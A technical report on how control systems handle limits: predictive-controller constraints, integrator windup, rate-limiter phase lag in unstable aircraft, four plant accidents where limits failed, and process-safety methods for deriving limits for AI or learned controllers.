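Some commercial products still used shortcuts to handle limits in 1999. PFC, from the French company Adersa, calculated its answer without limits and then clipped it, which made it fast enough for missile tracking. DMC-plus, a descendant of the Shell algorithm, held any command that would exceed its limit at that limit and recalculated the others. Both methods kept the commands in range but reduced performance by an amount that Qin and Badgwell call difficult to predict.

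### Hard limits, soft limits and penalties

The calculation restrains the size of a move in two ways. RΔt is a hard limit that no move may exceed. The term λ(Δu_j)² is a penalty that makes the optimiser favour smaller moves without forbidding large ones.

A one-step example shows the difference. Let e be the error and suppose that one unit of command removes one unit of error. Minimising (e − Δu)² + λ(Δu)² gives

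Δu = e / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the controller corrects half the error at each step, however large the error is.

| Error | Move with the penalty only | Move with a hard limit of 5 only | Move with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty makes everyday control gentler and more tolerant of errors in the model, but a large enough error still produces a large move. Only the hard limit counts as a rate-of-change limit in an action envelope. Likewise, in learned controllers, a penalty on large moves in the training reward discourages them but does not rule them out.

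Limits on outputs are harder to enforce than limits on commands. In the earlier reactor example, the temperature kept rising even at the maximum cooling the envelope allowed. A hard temperature limit would eventually leave the optimiser with no solution. A soft limit permits a violation s_j but penalises its size, so the optimiser still returns an answer, which here is the maximum permitted cooling.

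Hard output limits can also make a controller unstable when a process first responds in the wrong direction. The water level in a boiler drum does this because cold feedwater collapses some of the steam bubbles, so the level falls before it rises. If the level is near its lower limit, a hard limit on the next few predictions may rule out the extra feedwater needed to refill the drum. The optimiser would then cut the flow, which raises the level briefly and then drains the drum.

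### Industrial use by 1999

Qin and Badgwell collected data from the suppliers of MPC software, who reported more than 4,600 applications by the end of 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. The count is rough because each supplier decided what to call an application. Of the applications the suppliers classified, 67% were in refining. The largest controller, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 commands.

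Every product allowed hard maximum, minimum and rate-of-change limits on commands. Limits on outputs were mostly soft. Three products offered hard output limits as an option, and two of these ranked those hard limits so the controller could drop the least important when it could not satisfy them all. If an engineer enters a safe operating limit as a soft output limit, the controller may exceed it, so the plant still needs its protection system.

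Refiners had reason to want good handling of limits, because the most profitable operating point often lies where several limits meet. A controller that reduces variation lets operators move closer to those limits, but the plant then has less margin if the model is wrong. Only Honeywell let engineers use estimates of model error directly in the controller design. The other suppliers relied on simulation, which cannot cover every combination of limits that might become active. Most products could detect a sensor that had failed completely but generally missed one that drifted within its normal range.

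### Integrator windup

Conventional PID loops kept running below these predictive controllers, and limits cause a different problem in them, called integrator windup. The integral part of a PID controller adds up the error over time and keeps changing the command until the error disappears. If a limit blocks the command, the error persists and the sum keeps growing.

Suppose a heating valve has an upper limit of 70%, and the integral part of its controller adds one percentage point per minute for each degree of error. The valve reaches 70% while the process is still 5 degrees too cold, and stays there for 20 minutes. By then the calculated command has risen to 170%. When the process warms to 5 degrees above its target, the calculated command falls by 5 points a minute. Ignoring the other two parts of the controller, the valve does not begin to close for another 20 minutes.

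MathWorks' *Improve PID Design to Handle Plant Constraints* lists two remedies. Clamping stops the sum from growing while the command is at its limit. Back-calculation feeds the difference between the sent command and the calculated command back into the sum:

dI/dt = K_i e + (u_sent − u_calculated) / T

Here I is the integral part, e is the error, K_i is the integral gain and T sets how quickly the correction acts. With T = 1 minute, the calculated command in the example settles at 75% instead of climbing to 170%, and the valve starts to close after about 40 seconds. MathWorks warns that a badly tuned correction can itself cause oscillation or a slow recovery.

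A rate limit causes windup in the same way, because the calculated command runs ahead of the one the plant receives. The remedy works only if the controller receives the command as it leaves the last limiter. An AI system that writes setpoints for a PID loop also needs to know when that loop is at its limit, because otherwise it may keep raising the setpoint. When a lower-level loop was at its limit, many predictive controllers allowed the command to move only away from that limit.

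### How a rate limit delays a command

An engineer can remove windup, which is a fault in the controller's memory, but a rate limit also delays the command itself. Suppose the command is a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω (in radians per second). Its maximum rate of change is Aω. If this is below the rate limit R, the command passes unchanged. If Aω is more than about 1.86 times R, the limiter's output always changes at the maximum rate, which turns the sine wave into a triangular wave.

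The triangular wave climbs at speed R for half a period, π/ω, so it rises by πR/ω in total and peaks at half that height above the midpoint. It keeps climbing until it meets the requested command on the way down. If this happens at an angle φ after the request's own peak, the request has fallen to A cos φ. Setting the two heights equal gives

A cos φ = πR / (2ω)

φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

For example, suppose a valve command swings 10% to either side of its midpoint with a period of 60 seconds, and the rate limit is 0.5% per second. Then ω is about 0.105 radians per second, and the command's fastest change is 1.05% per second, just over twice the limit. The formula gives a lag of arccos(0.75), or about 41 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, so the valve reverses about 7 seconds after the command does.

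| Requested swing to either side | Swing that the valve makes | Phase delay | Delay in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | none | none |
| 10% | 7.5% | 41° | 7 seconds |
| 15% | 7.5% | 60° | 10 seconds |
| 30% | 7.5% | 76° | 13 seconds |

The delay matters because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the process in the direction it is already moving. Engineers design a loop with a phase margin, the extra delay it can tolerate before an oscillation sustains itself. A loop with a 45-degree margin would have only 4 degrees left after the delay caused by the 10% swing in the table.

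The limiter also weakens the correction, so the phase margin alone does not determine whether an oscillation grows. A weaker correction often helps in a process that settles by itself, but makes matters worse in one that runs away without control. In a runaway process, a growing swing increases the delay, which makes the swing grow further. Tests with small disturbances do not reveal this because they never activate the limiter.

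### Evidence from unstable aircraft

The clearest accounts of this failure come from aviation, where designers made some fighters unstable on purpose to improve their performance. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell who also taught at MIT, discussed these aircraft in a 1989 lecture, later published as "Respect the Unstable" (Stein, 2003). He argued from the equations of motion that a controller with limited actuators can stabilise an unstable system only locally. If a disturbance pushes the system far enough, no permitted command can bring it back. The argument applies to limits on an actuator's speed as well as its range.

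His main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, a pitching movement could double in about an eighth of a second. In a simulation with rate-limited control surfaces, the aircraft overshot small commands by about 100% but then settled. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and slightly larger ones made the aircraft diverge. The real X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident, so the simulation shows a danger at the edge of the aircraft's range rather than in normal flight.

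Even a stable system's response can change abruptly. *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* derives the conditions for jump resonance, in which a small change in the input makes a steady oscillation jump to a different size.

A prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen crashed on landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The same pilot was flying both times and survived. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993), the Swedish accident board's report on the second crash, attributes both accidents to deficiencies in the control system.

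In the 1993 accident, the pilot was levelling out from a slow turn and moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, and his correction drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. The aircraft's responses then lagged further and further behind his commands, and he reacted with more large stick movements. The automatic stabiliser was using the same surfaces, and its commands added to his. About 2.5 seconds after he began to level out, the aircraft was beyond control.

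The pilot had exceeded the permitted angle between the wing and the airflow, but later simulations showed that the aircraft could lose control in the same way well below that angle. Engineers had known that this kind of loss of control was possible, but judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to steer in a way that would use it up. Statens haverikommission considered this judgement reasonable, but found that nobody had analysed the effects of the rate limit thoroughly enough across the whole range of flight conditions.

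Simulator tests had missed part of the problem because pilots moved the stick less than they did in flight, which made them less likely to reach the rate limit. Three test pilots landed an aircraft and the simulator in similar turbulence. On the investigators' measure of stick activity, they averaged 14, 24 and 11 in flight, and 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The simulator did not move, showed a simple outside view and put the pilots under less stress.

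The aircraft had a warning for saturated control surfaces. During an evaluation in the spring of 1993, pilots found it distracting, noticed no loss of handling when it came on, and recommended reducing or removing it. Engineers had also delayed all such warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms. In the accident, the warning appeared after the pilot had lost control.

Saab's engineers kept rate limits and tried to reduce the delay they cause. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) explain in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* that the Gripen's control system typically had a phase margin of 45 degrees, which a saturated limiter reduced drastically. The engineers placed limiters in software ahead of the hydraulic actuators to keep the actuators from saturating, and added phase compensation so that the output would reverse when the request did, without first catching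 up with it. In the 60-second example, this would remove most of the 7-second delay. The output then no longer matches the request, so the limiter also has to bring the two back together once the request slows down. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* therefore requires sufficiently slow commands to pass through unchanged.

### Plant processes with the same weakness

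Most plant processes are far slower than a fighter aircraft and many settle by themselves, so a rate limit usually just makes control sluggish. The danger is greatest in processes that are unstable without control. In some chemical reactors, a rise in temperature increases the heat released by the reaction faster than it increases the cooling. Stein also applied his argument to the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power.

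A simple model shows how much a rate limit can cost. Let x be the number of degrees by which a reactor is too hot, and suppose that this excess grows by 10% per minute without extra cooling. Let c be the extra cooling, in degrees per minute, with a maximum of 1:

dx/dt = 0.1x − c

If full cooling is available at once, the controller can recover from any excess below 10 degrees, because above that the excess grows faster than the cooling can reduce it. If the cooling has to ramp up over τ minutes, the excess grows in the meantime. Solving the equation gives the largest excess from which recovery is possible:

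x_max = 10 × (1 − e^(−0.1τ)) / (0.1τ)

| Time to reach full extra cooling | Largest recoverable excess |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 10 °C |
| 5 minutes | 7.9 °C |
| 10 minutes | 6.3 °C |
| 20 minutes | 4.3 °C |

These figures assume the best possible controller, which starts the ramp immediately and continues it without pausing. A controller that starts late or reverses direction has a smaller margin.

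Stein's rule of thumb for unstable aircraft was that the hardware should respond reliably at frequencies at least ten times the rate at which the instability grows. For this reactor, that would mean responding well to swings with a period of about six minutes. The cooling valve could follow such swings up to 12 percentage points to either side with a rate limit of 12 points per minute, but only up to 2 points with a limit of 2 points per minute.

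Rate limits can destabilize tank level control in a different way. A tank accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, so its level lags a swinging valve by a quarter of a cycle. The integral part of a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative part) adds as much as another quarter, and a deeply saturated rate limiter adds almost a quarter more. The proportional part recovers less than a quarter, so for large enough swings the total delay can exceed half a cycle. The oscillation can then grow until the valve reaches the end of its range or the tank overflows, even though the same loop damps small swings well.

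If the flow through a gas compressor falls too low, it can reverse within a fraction of a second, and a recycle valve has to open quickly to prevent this. The valve can close slowly, but if the same rate limit applied to opening, it would open too late to prevent the reversal.

### Training and testing with the limiter in place

A controller trained without a rate limiter learns the timing of a process that responds promptly. Once an engineer adds the limiter, the process responds more slowly, and the delay grows with the size of the controller's commands. The controller may then react to the delay by making larger corrections, as the Gripen's pilot did. The clipping rule still keeps every command within its limits, but it does not guarantee that the loop is stable.

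The limiter therefore has to run inside the simulation during training. The controller also needs the last command sent to the plant as an input, because the effect of a proposal depends on it. With a limit of 12 points per step, a proposal of 60% moves a valve from 55% to 60%, but moves a valve at 20% only to 32%. A controller that sees only the temperature cannot distinguish the two cases. When the training data come from a real plant, they should include both the proposed and the sent command, or the program may learn to associate a result with a command that the plant never received. The same applies to a safety filter or reference governor that alters commands before they reach the plant.

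Tests need disturbances large enough to hold the limiter at its maximum speed for several cycles, at the frequencies where the loop is most sensitive. Engineers can also record how often the limiter is active. In Saab's simulated landings, pilots had to work very hard to keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task at their rate limit. That figure applies to one aircraft and one task, so a plant would need its own. The Gripen tests also suggest comparing command activity in the simulator with activity on the plant, because a controller that moves less in simulation than on the plant will seldom reach the limit in simulation.

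If R changes later, the controller needs new tests even if nobody retrains it. Halving the rate limit as a precaution, for example, doubles the time a valve needs to respond to an upset. Software limits can improve an unstable system when the designer accounts for them from the start, and Hess and Snell (1997) propose a method for doing this in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*. But training cannot restore the control authority that a limit removes. If the reactor in the table needs ten minutes to reach full extra cooling, even a perfectly trained controller cannot recover from an excess of 7 degrees. The engineer has to allow a faster ramp or give the protection system a cooling route that the rate limit does not restrict.

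## Four events outside the assumed operating conditions, 1986 to 2005

Between 1986 and 2005, two reactors, a gas plant and a refinery entered conditions that their limits did not cover. Human operators ran all four plants with conventional automation, not AI. The investigations are useful because they record the assumption behind each limit and which ordinary action became dangerous when that assumption was false.

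### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons and boiling water to remove the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so reactivity could rise when more of it turned to steam. A rise in power then made more steam, which raised the power again.

The operators had to maintain a minimum "operating reactivity margin", the reactivity the core would gain if they withdrew every control rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. At full power the margin was normally 26 to 30 rods, and running below 26 required the chief engineer's permission. At 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once.

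According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the operators thought this limit kept enough rods available to spread power evenly through a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. The written procedures treated it the same way. But the margin also determined how strongly steam affected reactivity and whether the shutdown system worked.

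Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed away the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower core rose before the absorber could reach it from above. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Calculations after the accident showed how much the result depended on the margin:

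| Margin when the rods start to move | Effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 rods | Reactivity falls by less than one dollar in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reactivity rises during the first eight seconds |

On 25 April 1986 the operators began reducing power to test whether a slowing turbine could keep the coolant pumps running. The regional grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor spent about eleven hours at half power. Soon after midnight the power dropped unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts of heat. Xenon was building up and absorbing neutrons, so the operators had to withdraw more control rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test, although the plan called for 700.

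The margin was then about eight rods. Probably nobody in the control room knew this, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres away and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button, and investigators never established why. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts, and after another six seconds a pressure signal indicated that fuel channels had burst.

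The IAEA is not certain what started the power surge at Chernobyl. Coolant flow was falling during the test, which would have produced extra steam, and the IAEA thinks the control rods probably contributed decisively. General Design Criterion 28 requires American designers to limit the reactivity that an accident can add, but at Chernobyl the shutdown system could add reactivity.

The operators had broken the 15-rod limit, but the reactor had no minimum power limit. The agency's first report, in 1986, stated that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, and the 1992 report corrected this.

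A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, described how the reactor could have reached a similar state without any action by the staff. If an automatic system cut the power from full load when the margin was 26 rods, xenon could reduce the margin to below 15 rods in about an hour. The reactor would then be at 200 to 300 megawatts, a level the procedures allowed. Shutting it down then, by hand or automatically, could have had the same result.

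Engineers had discovered the rod effect in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The chief designer proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods, but the plants never adopted the restriction.

After the accident the Soviet authorities doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and banned steady operation below 700 megawatts. They also modified the reactor so that its safety depended less on these limits. New rods left no water column at the bottom of the core, and extra fixed absorbers weakened the effect of steam. A new fast system could remove more than two dollars of reactivity in less than 2.5 seconds.

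### LaSalle-2, 1988

LaSalle-2, in Illinois, is a boiling-water reactor in which the water slows the neutrons, so steam reduces reactivity. Recirculation pumps push water through the core. A faster flow sweeps out steam bubbles and raises the power, so operators can adjust power without moving the control rods.

Operators follow the reactor's state on a power-flow map, with core flow on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. If the rods stay still, a change in flow moves the reactor along a sloping line. Withdrawing rods moves it to a higher line. When the pumps stop, the reactor moves down and to the left along its line, and a reactor that started on a high line ends up with a lot of power for very little flow.

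This region of the map is prone to oscillation. If the flow into a fuel channel dips briefly, more steam forms. The bubbles take time to rise and resist the flow most near the top of the channel, so much of the resistance arrives late and can reinforce the next dip. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* gives the delay as up to half a cycle.

Engineers measure stability by the decay ratio, the size of one swing divided by the size of the one before. At a ratio of 0.6, a disturbance shrinks to 8% of its original size after five swings, while at 1.0 it never dies away. The licensing calculation for LaSalle-2 gave 0.60, and the NRC accepted anything below 0.8 as evidence of stability.

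The plant's rules for this part of the operating range were therefore loose. If both pumps stopped, operators had six hours to start working towards a shutdown. In 1984 General Electric, which built the reactor, had advised owners to insert control rods immediately after such a trip. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988), LaSalle left this advice out of its procedures because the margin seemed substantial.

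On 9 March 1988 the reactor was at 84% power when a technician testing an instrument opened the wrong valve. The pressure pulse registered as a low water level, and both pumps tripped automatically. Power fell to about 40%. The sudden drop also upset the heaters that warm the water returning to the reactor, and their controls shut off the steam supply to protect the turbine. The returning water cooled by about 25 °C over four minutes, which raised the power slightly and made the core less stable.

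About five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw the power swinging between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds. A faster recorder, which they could not see, showed much larger swings. The NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988) estimates that the swings reached at least 100 percentage points from trough to peak. Earlier swings of this kind had usually measured 5 to 15 points and never more than 25, according to the NRC's June bulletin (1988).

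One of the plant's automatic trips was supposed to act at a lower power when the flow was low. With the pumps off, its threshold was 51%. To prevent false alarms from brief spikes, the system first smoothed the signal with a filter whose time constant was 6 seconds. Such a filter multiplies an oscillation of frequency f by

1 / √(1 + (2πf × 6)²)

At the observed 0.45 cycles per second, smoothing multiplied the size of the swings by about 0.06, reducing a swing of 50 points to either side to about 3 points. The smoothed signal never exceeded 45%, and the trip did not act.

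The operators recognised the instability but had no clear instructions for ending it. They tried to restart a pump, since more flow normally moves the reactor away from the unstable region, but interlocks prevented the restart. An NRC memo (1988) later warned that restarting pumps after losing the feedwater heaters could add reactivity while the power was already oscillating. About seven minutes after the pumps stopped, the crew was preparing to shut the reactor down by hand when a separate trip, based on the unsmoothed power signal, shut it down at 118%. The fuel was undamaged.

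The NRC inspectors found no violations. When General Electric repeated the stability calculation with data from the event, the result was very sensitive to flow, water temperature and the distribution of power in the core. Past experience had given little warning. A search of records since 1980 found 167 trips of one or both pumps at operating reactors but, as the NRC noted, owners did not have to report small oscillations, so nobody knew how many of those reactors had come close to a similar event.

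### How the exclusion regions developed

In a December 1988 bulletin, the NRC endorsed General Electric's interim scheme, which marked three regions on the map and restricted entry to them. The NRC also asked plants without effective automatic protection to shut down by hand whenever both pumps stopped, and asked owners to recheck the boundaries for any new fuel design.

On 15 August 1992 another boiling-water reactor, WNP-2 in Washington State, began to oscillate during start-up, and its operators promptly shut it down. The order in which they had withdrawn the control rods had concentrated power near the bottom of the core and in certain fuel channels. The NRC's *Long-Term Solutions and Upgrade of Interim Operating Recommendations for Thermal-Hydraulic Instabilities* (1994) explains that boundaries based only on power and flow relied on a more usual power distribution. A reactor's position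 on the map was therefore not enough to show that it was stable.

The permanent designs handled this in different ways. Two American plants, Grand Gulf and River Bend, chose a system with three regions:

| Region | What happens on entry |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | The system shuts the reactor down or inserts selected rods |
| Restricted | An alarm sounds, and operators may enter on purpose only if they control the power distribution |
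| Monitored | Entry is free, but a computer looks for oscillations |

In another design, a computer combines signals from detectors throughout the core and trips the reactor when it finds an oscillation. It switches on whenever flow is below 60% and power is above 30%. That boundary can be rough because the computer measures the oscillation directly, so a mistake in predicting which cores are stable matters less. The design still depends on the detectors and software recognising the oscillation in time.

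### Longford, 1998

At Longford, in Victoria, Australia, Esso's Gas Plant 1 used a light oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. Operators called the fresh oil lean and the loaded oil rich. A heat exchanger called GP905 used hot lean oil to warm the bottom of a distillation column, which normally ran at about 100 °C, according to *Lessons from Longford* (Weiss, 2018). The exchanger's designers did not expect it to become colder than the surrounding air.

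On 25 September 1998, the lean oil pumps at Longford, Australia, stopped, and the flow did not return for more than three hours. Cold rich oil kept passing through the exchanger. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado explain in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia* that liquid condensate had also entered the rich oil. When the pressure fell, the condensate evaporated more strongly than usual and chilled the stream. The engineering consultancy Worley gives an estimated temperature of −48 °C, far below the metal's minimum design temperature.

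The operators then restarted the flow of warm oil, as they would have after any interruption. The shell of the exchanger warmed while the end piece stayed cold, which put the joint between them under high stress. A temperature difference of 60 degrees could produce a stress of about 200 MPa in fully restrained steel, and the cold had made the metal brittle. The break began at a flaw in a weld from 1969.

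Marsh (2023) reports in *Deethaniser Reboiler Catastrophic Failure* that more than 10 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and drifted 170 metres to a set of fired heaters, where they ignited. Two workers died and eight were injured.

The design temperature existed, but it did not guide the operators. In Dawson's *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (1999), a Royal Commission found it "difficult to understand" why the procedures never mentioned the importance of lean oil flow (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 1999). Esso had never carried out the hazard study of the plant that its own safety system required. The commission concluded that the staff would have learned about the danger of low temperatures from such a study, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*.

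An action envelope based on normal operation would have allowed the fatal command, because the command only returned the oil to its usual flow. A rate-of-change limit on the oil valve would have reduced the temperature mismatch, but the metal would have remained brittle until it warmed up. Preventing the fracture required a check on the metal's temperature before any warm oil could flow.

In 2000 Victoria introduced rules requiring large hazardous sites to identify such dangers and show, in a document called a safety case, how they controlled them.

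### Texas City, 2005

The raffinate splitter at BP's Texas City refinery was a distillation tower more than 50 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only about the bottom three metres. The start-up procedure specified a liquid level about halfway up the gauge's range and limited heating to 50 °F (about 28 °C) per hour.

During the start-up on 23 March 2005, the operators left the outlet valve shut for about three hours while feed continued to enter. The rise in level depends on the inflow, the outflow and the tower's cross-section A:

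dh/dt = (F_in − F_out) / A

About 130 cubic metres of liquid an hour entered a tower with a cross-section of about 11 square metres. Nothing was leaving, so the level rose by almost 12 metres an hour. By noon it was about 30 metres, fifteen times the normal level, while the gauge showed it at 2.64 metres and falling.

The gauge measured the buoyancy of a float. Once the float was fully submerged, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, not its level. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell while the tower filled. The level limit relied on the liquid's surface being within the gauge's range.

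The operators also heated the tower at roughly one and a half times the permitted rate. Slower heating would have given them more time to discover that the tower was overfull. But the permitted rate was set for a normal liquid level, and even at that rate the overfull tower would eventually have boiled.

They finally opened the outlet, the usual remedy for a high level, but this made matters worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The hotter feed increased the boiling and pushed liquid out of the top. The liquid filled an old relief drum and then erupted from the drum's stack in what the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2025) describes as a "geyser-like release". The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, and injured about 180.

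The CSB found that BP should not have started the tower while a level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were faulty. EHS Today, citing the investigators, reported that the level had been too high in 13 of 16 earlier start-ups since 2000, and that the pressure had reached at least twice its normal value in eight. BP had investigated none of them. Operators had a reason to overfill the tower, since too low a level could interrupt the flow to the furnace and damage it.

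In 2002 BP considered connecting the tower to a flare, which could have burned off the vapour safely, but decided against it. After the explosion the company said it would remove stacks of this type from all its US refineries, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. The CSB recommended that distillation towers have several independent level indicators and displays that compare the flow in with the flow out, which would have shown that the tower was filling even with a broken gauge.

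### Violated limits and outdated limits

A limit can fail because somebody violates it or because it doesn't protect the plant even when everybody obeys it. In the second case, the limit may be outdated, or it may have been unsuitable from the start without anybody noticing until conditions changed.

| Event | Limit | What the limit assumed | Action that became dangerous | Violated or outdated? |
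|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | At least 15 rods' worth of margin | The margin mattered mainly for spreading the power | Inserting the rods | Both |
| LaSalle-2 | Calculated decay ratio below 0.8 | The core would behave as calculated | Restarting a pump | Outdated |
| Longford | Lowest design temperature of the metal | Hot oil would keep the vessel warm | Restarting warm oil | Exceeded, but absent from the operating procedures |
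| Texas City | Level within the gauge's range, heating at 28 °C per hour | The gauge showed the true level | Heating the tower, then draining it | Violated |

To tell the two apart, an investigator can ask whether the event would still have happened if everyone had followed the written limits. The Texas City overflow probably would not have, because an open outlet and a normal level would have prevented it. The LaSalle-2 event happened without anyone breaking the limits. At Longford, the operators had no instruction that would have stopped the restart.

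Chernobyl is harder to classify. Shutting down when the margin reached 15 would probably have prevented the accident, because the rods still reduced reactivity, though slowly. But the rule did not ensure a safe rod pattern, since different arrangements could give the same total. The automatic power cut described by the Soviet commission could also bring the margin below 15 anyway.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Software that enforces a limit can prevent violations. If the limit is outdated, the software keeps the plant inside the wrong boundary, and somebody has to recalculate the boundary or measure the hazard directly. Repeated violations can also mean that a limit does not suit the work. After 13 high levels in 16 start-ups, BP should have asked why its operators kept overfilling the tower and whether the gauge could measure those levels.

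### How far these cases apply to automatic controllers

Some of the problems were specific to human operators. An automatic controller would not have heated the Texas City tower too fast out of habit, and with a working valve it would have opened the outlet as soon as the level rose above its target. It would not have improvised a new version of the Chernobyl test unless someone had given it the freedom to. It could have handled the workload at low power, where an operator might need to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an automatic controller would violate a limit.

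The outdated limits carry over much better to AI controllers, because the plant responds to a command in the same way whoever sends it. At LaSalle-2, automatic systems caused part of the trouble by stopping the pumps and cutting off the heaters. A controller at Longford with the same procedures would have had no reason to leave the oil off. At Texas City, once the liquid had risen past the gauge, a controller that relied on the gauge would have had the same wrong reading as the operators.

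Training could also leave a learned controller with the same gaps in knowledge as its designers. NRC inspectors reported that the owner of LaSalle-2 tried and failed to reproduce the event there on the plant's training simulator. A controller trained on that simulator would never have encountered the oscillation. Soviet designers had no calculations of how steam affected the RBMK's reactivity below half power, so a simulator built from their data could not have shown the danger in that range. Records of past restarts at Longford would have been just as misleading if the exchanger had been warm every time.

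Automation is better suited to fast events if it has the right instructions. The NRC found that some oscillations could exceed safety limits in about a minute, so it preferred automatic protection to relying on operators. But the crews at LaSalle-2 and WNP-2 recognised a condition that their written limits had not prevented. A controller that checks only its envelope cannot do this, so it needs separate checks for signs that the plant is behaving unexpectedly, such as an oscillation or a level that is inconsistent with the flows.

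These four events show that a fallback command can itself be dangerous. An engineer might program a controller to shut down, restart a pump, restore a flow or drain a tower when it reaches a limit. Each of these actions therefore needs a safety analysis for the abnormal states in which the controller would use it, as well as for normal operation. Because the events were chosen for their bad outcomes, they cannot be used to estimate how often limits become outdated.

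## How process plants calculate safe limits, 1992 to 2026

The heat exchanger at Longford had a minimum design temperature, but no procedure linked that temperature to the flow of warm oil. A US rule that took effect in May 1992 requires owners of hazardous chemical processes to document such links. Engineers now have a fairly standard method for calculating a controller's limit from a hazard, although the rule prescribes only part of it.

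### The US process safety rule

The rule covers processes that hold at least a listed quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text in the eCFR, requires owners to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of deviations. The operating procedures must include operating limits and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation, and must cover start-up, normal running, temporary operation and emergency shutdown.

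The rule contains no formula for any of these limits. OSHA, the workplace safety agency that enforces the rule, asks in its guidance only for a qualitative estimate of the consequences.

The terms also cause confusion. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, many companies speak of "safe operating limits", while the rule refers separately to safe limits and operating limits. An operating limit may exist only to protect product quality or save energy, so engineers need to find out whether a company's "safe operating limit" is a safe limit or an operating limit before they copy it into an AI controller's envelope.

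Before changing the process technology, owners must review the technical basis and safety effects of the change, unless it is a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a PID loop with a learned controller would almost certainly need this review. It is less clear whether retraining the controller later would, because a neural network may have no design specification apart from its training data and test results.

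### From a hazard to a required reliability

The rule also requires a hazard analysis, which a team must revalidate at least every five years. Permitted methods include the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. The team divides the plant drawing into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. For each combination, it lists possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

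For a storage tank, "more level" might lead the team to consider a controller that opens the inlet valve too far. The consequence is an overflow, and the safeguards are a high-level alarm and a trip. A controller that writes setpoints for several sections at once complicates the study, because the team examines one section at a time and may miss a dangerous combination of setpoints.

HAZOP identifies the event but not how reliable the safeguards have to be. Many companies calculate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which starts with how often the initiating failure occurs and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails:

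f = f₀ × P₁ × P₂ × ...

Suppose the tank's level control fails dangerously once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm or responds wrongly one time in ten. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system. The trip fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard or a trip that fails no more than once in a thousand demands.

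The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the controller use the same level gauge, a faulty gauge can both start the event and keep the alarm from sounding, so the operator's probability of failing to respond becomes 1 instead of 0.1.

Standards classify trips by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 trip fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level fails a tenth as often as the one below it.

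The initiating frequency has a lower bound too. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for protection systems in the process industry, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, notes that claiming a lower rate makes the control loop a SIL 1 safety system. A supplier who promises that an AI controller will fail dangerously only once per century would therefore have to design, test and maintain it as a safety system.

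### Separating protection from control

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61511 in 2003. Its current set, *Functional safety* (2026), still contains the 2016 second edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment.

Under the standard, engineers normally separate the protection system from the basic control system. According to the 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, separation reduces the number of faults that can disable both systems, makes the protection system easier to validate and secure, requires less analysis, and leaves engineers free to change the control system.

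Developers may want to retrain a learned controller every few months. If the trip shares no hardware, software or measurements with the controller, they can do this without validating the trip again, but they still have to check whether the new version will cause more trips.

### How the limits nest

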